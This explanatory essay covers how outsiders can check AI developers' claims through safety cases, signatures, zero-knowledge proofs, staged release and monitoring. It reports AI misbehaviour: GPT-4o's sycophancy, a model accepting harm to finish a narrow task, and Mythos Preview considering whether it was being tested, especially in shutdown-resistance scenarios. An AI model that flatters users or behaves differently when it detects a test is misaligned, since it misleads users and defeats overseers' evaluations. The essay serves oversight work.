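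A developer can find and disclose a flaw in its model without fixing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents it discusses on poor operational security and on two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in reports on earlier models but had not removed them.

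### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Makers of railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft have long had to write them. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one. The developer can then combine process evidence with product evidence, and a reviewer can more easily see where each is needed.

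Suppose a developer claims that, on one hospital's machines, its scan-reading tool misses at most 5% of tumours wider than one centimetre. The safety case might contain four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool meets the limit | It missed 35 tumours in a test of 1,000 scans | The doctors who labelled the scans overlooked the hardest tumours |
| The test was fair | Records show that the scans were not in the training data and that staff reported every run | Copies of the scans had entered the training data under other names |
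| The hospital uses the tested version | The files have the same digital fingerprint | Someone changed the settings or the software around the model |
| Conditions have not changed | The hospital compares new scans with the test scans every month | The hospital buys a new scanner between comparisons |

Only the test in the top row measures how well the tool finds tumours. The other rows list reasons why a result from last spring still applies to a patient today. If any of those reasons stops holding, the hospital no longer knows how many tumours the tool misses, even though the test result has not changed.

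The National Research Council suggests that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. That is realistic for the scanning tool but much harder for a general model, because the developer must first decide what the main claim is.

Anthropic has published arguments of this type about catastrophic risks. It began with a pilot, in which Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misbehaving models into eight main claims. One is that a severe and pervasive hidden fault is very unlikely. The support includes experience with earlier models, an examination of how the company trained the current ones, and alignment test results. Other claims concern whether monitoring and security would limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

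The company lists the weaknesses of its own argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. The first weakness could undermine more than one branch of the argument. If earlier models also recognised their tests, the company's good experience with them partly reflects how they behaved when they knew they were being tested.

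A safety case can also become an attempt to prove what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved. A reviewer of an AI safety case should therefore be able to say what evidence would have made the developer abandon its main claim.

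### Signatures and cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can verify some of the smaller claims without relying on anyone's honesty. A developer can sign a model by computing a digital fingerprint of its files and combining it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the developer signed exactly these files and that nobody has altered them since.

A signature covers only the files that the developer signed. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the problem before the company had restored the older model. Changing the instructions can just as easily make a model worse, and a signature on the model's files would stay valid either way.

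The hospital has a more basic difficulty, since its model runs on the developer's servers and it never sees the files. A zero-knowledge proof can help with this. It lets someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe such a calculation as

C(x, w) = y.

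Here x could be the hospital's question, y the answer, w the model's internal numbers, and C the procedure that turns a question into an answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, which ties it to the approved model without revealing w. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed model produced y from x. The hospital can check the proof without learning anything about w.

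These proofs take a lot of computation for large models. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider them best suited to on-demand audits and compare them with methods that need less computation but give weaker guarantees. One of those methods took 22 seconds per token (roughly a word or part of a word) on a fairly small language model, so a 300-token answer would take almost two hours.

Checking a random sample of answers takes much less work than checking every answer. Suppose a developer gives a million answers a day and secretly uses an inferior model for 1% of them. If an auditor demands proofs for one in every 1,000 answers, the chance of missing the substitution is less than one in 20,000. But if the developer uses the inferior model for a single patient's answer, the auditor has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing.

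Even a perfect proof shows only that the approved model gave the answer. The answer may still be wrong, and an auditor has to decide whether the model complies with the law. Such a proof would not have exposed Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory, and the deception was part of that approved software. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them would pass for the same reason.

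### Gradual release and monitoring

Some flaws will get past every check before release, but a developer can limit how many people they affect. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its updates in stages so that a fault would crash a small group of computers first.

Suppose a medical model answers ten million questions a day and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. A full release would produce 1,000 dangerous answers a day, or 14,000 in two weeks. Starting with 1% of users would reduce the two-week total to 140. But if staff learn of only one dangerous answer in 20, they will have to recognise that something is wrong with the model from about seven scattered complaints.

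A gradual release depends on someone measuring the right thing. OpenAI first tried the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small number of users, and their ratings encouraged the company to go ahead. After the full release, OpenAI took about two days to see that the model was misbehaving and roughly another day to restore the old version.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that regulators should now rely less on pre-release tests and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and permission that developers must renew. One reason it gives is that in about 29% of the records from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, and it did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown and acting with great autonomy. Brundage and colleagues would add automatic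 tools to periodic audits to detect changes in a model's behaviour and settings.

Developers commonly monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used UK AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

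The hospital can add a check that does not depend on the model's reasoning by comparing its diagnoses with what surgeons and laboratories later find, and reporting the differences to the developer. These findings may come the same day for a broken bone, but may take years for a tumour that the model missed and no doctor suspected.
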